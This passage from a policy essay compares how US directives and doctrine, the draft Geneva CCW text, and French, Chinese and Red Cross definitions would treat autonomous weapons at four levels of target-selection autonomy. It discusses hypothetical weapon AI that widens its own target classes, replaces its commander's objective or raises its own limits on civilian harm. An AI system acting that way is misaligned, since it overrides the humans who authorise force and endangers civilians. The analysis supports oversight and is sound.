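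A second definition in the memorandum supports part of Roff's objection. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals" with authority, direction and control. A natural reading of "individuals" excludes software. A level 4 weapon that replaced its commander's objective with its own would therefore be hard to reconcile with the policy, but a level 2 weapon could comply if an individual had approved its class of targets.

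The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without official knowledge and approval. This matters for target lists because a software update could change which vehicles a weapon recognises as launchers without anyone editing the list. The rule keeps approval of such changes with the government, but it also weakens a company's power to restrain how a force uses its software. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken action against the AI company Anthropic for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

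A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried update. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He added that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, so that a country hosting American forces would withdraw their access to its bases. On this argument, a wrong entry on a target list could lead to the United States losing the use of foreign bases.

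### A targeting doctrine for future systems

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg reviewed it for a report republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

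Neither phrase corresponds to a single level. An AI that initiates an attack on an approved model of launcher is at level 2, but one that initiates a new campaign is at level 4. Human monitoring also requires a communications link, so in a valley where signals are jammed, a system meant to have a human monitor would operate without one unless it stopped whenever it lost contact.

The doctrine is also cautious in places. It tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any. It therefore gives commanders little help in deciding how wide a class of targets to approve.

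In response to Bloomberg, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing current practice and the doctrine chapter is about the future, so the two do not contradict each other. The statement is harder to reconcile with air defences such as Aegis and Patriot, which can already select targets on their own, though it may be accurate if the official did not count their older automation as AI. It is consistent with what is publicly known about weapons that attack targets on the ground. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States authorises fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly ruled this out.

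Doctrine allows a commander to plan for weapons that initiate attacks, but the directive still requires senior review of a new autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories before the force can field it.

### The Geneva clause on changing parameters

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The draft text from December 2025 includes a clause under which only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

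How a commander writes the parameters determines what this clause would forbid. If the parameters are "these three launchers", a weapon that adds a fourth has changed them. If they are "any launcher of this model in this valley before 03:00", the weapon can add the fourth without changing them. The clause therefore permits level 2 but rules out level 3, because a weapon approved to attack launchers could not decide to attack trucks. It also rules out level 4, because a weapon that replaces its objective has changed its mission.

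The clause would also apply to some less obvious cases. A weapon that adjusted its target profile as it learned could widen its class of targets without changing the name of the class. Software that raised its own limit on civilian harm, as Schmitt and Thurnher expect, would also breach the clause if that limit counts as a mission parameter. Hepworth and colleagues' robot ambulance, which exceeded its limit on detours to get a wounded soldier to hospital, might breach it too. A narrower clause could let machines tighten their own limits or take a longer road, but let only humans make changes that allow more force.

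A weapon whose parameters are broad from the start does not need to change them to attack a wide range of targets. According to their maker, the drones in the Bakhmut test could attack almost anything they recognised in their area, so they could have fully complied with the clause. The clause would be effective only alongside rules on how broad a class of targets, how large an area and how long a period a human may set.

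If a rule requires only that a human make the change, a junior technician could add "trucks" to a weapon's permitted targets. The commander's role would be better protected if the change had to come from someone with the authority to approve the original attack, as it does for entries on a US target list.

### The September draft

By September 2026, states were arguing over a stricter safeguard that would require humans to review targets selected by AI. According to a Washington Post report summarised by IANS, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove this and other key safeguards from the draft. On 4 September, the last day of that month's session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' opposition had made agreement doubtful.

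A review requirement is much stricter than the clause on parameters, because a person would have to review the fourth launcher itself even if the commander had approved every launcher of that model. The weapon could not attack the launcher without a communications link, so a jammed weapon could not operate at level 2. Depending on the wording, the requirement might also have covered software at headquarters that proposes targets for people to approve.

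Requiring a person to review each target would have been stricter than the United States' own policy, because Directive 3000.09 does not require this for targets that an approved autonomous weapon selects. Applied literally, the requirement would also have caused problems for missile defences, which may have only seconds to react. Drafters could have addressed this with an exception for incoming missiles and rockets, much like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, while keeping review for targets on the ground.

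Without a review requirement, a human would no longer have to see each target. How much the weapon chose for itself would then depend on how broad the parameters in the original approval were.

### What the review conference decided

States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules. According to a Guardian report summarised in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, more than 100 states wanted new law because they thought these weapons raised problems that existing law did not cover.

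The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia objected on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and the objection pushed the discussions into an informal format. The last night's talks ran until almost 5 a.m. on 21 November.

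Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to do so, but have not decided what the instrument will contain or whether it will be legally binding. The decision did not make the clause on parameters law, and any party can still block it.

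The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty and proposed spreading the work over five years. But the diplomats in Antena 3's account thought that Russia had obstructed the talks on purpose, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

Turkey, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which develop AI-enabled weapons, argued for a non-binding agreement. Turkey's STM, for example, makes the Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts think it attacked retreating forces in Libya without an operator, though the company disputes this. Antena 3 also reports that European and NATO states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, so opposition to binding rules may be weaker than it appears.

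Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the two-year extension of talks a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favorably, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year. Campaigners called the result watered down, and they have a good case, because the states that most need to agree can use two more years of consensus talks to field weapons that the rules would have restricted.

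Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt the clause on parameters without Russia's consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. It might still influence other countries' policies and could affect manufacturers that want to sell to members.

### Britain, France, China and the Red Cross

Britain may be moving towards delegating more targeting decisions to machines. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that British officials were considering whether humans must always choose targets, and the Russian news site 72news.ru summarised the report as saying that Britain might let AI choose them. The government has not announced such a change. Since 2022, British policy has called for human involvement that suits the context, which is flexible enough to allow some level 2 weapons. Dropping the expectation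 that a person picks each target would make it easier to use level 2 weapons against launchers on land, but would not by itself permit a weapon to define new classes of target.

France objects most strongly to weapons that can change their own rules. In 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use. Such a weapon would also act without the military command having assessed the situation. A weapon that attacks the fourth launcher under a commander's written limits has not changed its rules, so France would treat it as partly autonomous. A weapon that adds trucks as a new class of target would meet at least the first part of the definition.

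At the November conference, France tried to win support for a combination of binding and non-binding measures. This fits France's definition fairly well, since states could ban weapons that change their own rules and agree on looser guidance for the rest. But the definition does not limit how much a human may approve at the start. If a human approved a "framework" that covered every military vehicle in a province for a week, the weapon would make most of the choices without breaking any rules.

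China's definition is narrower still. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human control, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it "evolves". The last feature means the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. A level 3 weapon that learned to treat trucks as targets might have this feature, but it would fall outside the definition if an operator could still recall it.

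China can therefore support a ban without giving up much military capability, because few forces would want a weapon that they could never stop and that killed indiscriminately. The definition is useful as a minimum that almost everyone could accept, but it would exclude nearly all the weapons in this debate, including a drone that attacks whatever launchers it finds.

The International Committee of the Red Cross would restrict far more. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and on those aimed at people. It wants limits on the rest, including on what types of target they may attack, where and for how long. At the November conference, it said that life-and-death decisions must never be "handed over to machines". Its detailed proposals would still allow a weapon to choose among clearly military objects in a confined area. A weapon that adds its own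 classes of target would probably fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons.

### The rules at each level

The table applies these rules to the launcher example. Most entries for levels 3 and 4 are inferences, because few of the rules mention such weapons.

| Rule or definition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Ordinary approval | Senior review, except for some defences | Senior review, with no full list of targets to assess | No explicit ban, but very hard to approve |
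| Geneva clause on parameters | Allowed | Allowed within limits a human set | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Human review of AI-selected targets (removed) | Allowed | Only with a working link | Only with a working link | Covers the targets but perhaps not the objective |
| French definition | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Chinese definition | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if nobody can stop it and the other features are present | The same |
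| Red Cross proposals | Allowed | Narrow classes of objects only | Ruled out as too unpredictable | Ruled out as too unpredictable |

France, China and the Geneva clause all set their limits above level 2. The Pentagon requires senior officials' approval at level 2 but has no explicit ban above it. A weapon that may attack any launcher of an approved model could therefore need approval from three senior officials in Washington and still fall outside the French and Chinese definitions of an autonomous weapon.

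All these rules are easier to apply when the weapon's own software selects the target. Suppose software at headquarters detects the fourth launcher, adds it to the target list and sends its position to a missile without anyone approving the entry. The missile only flies to the position it received, so the arrangement looks like level 1. Under the 2023 directive an operator is a person, so the arrangement should not count as semi-autonomous, but officials who examined only the missile could miss this. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as the weapon system. A review would then have to establish who can change the list at every point along that chain, including headquarters.
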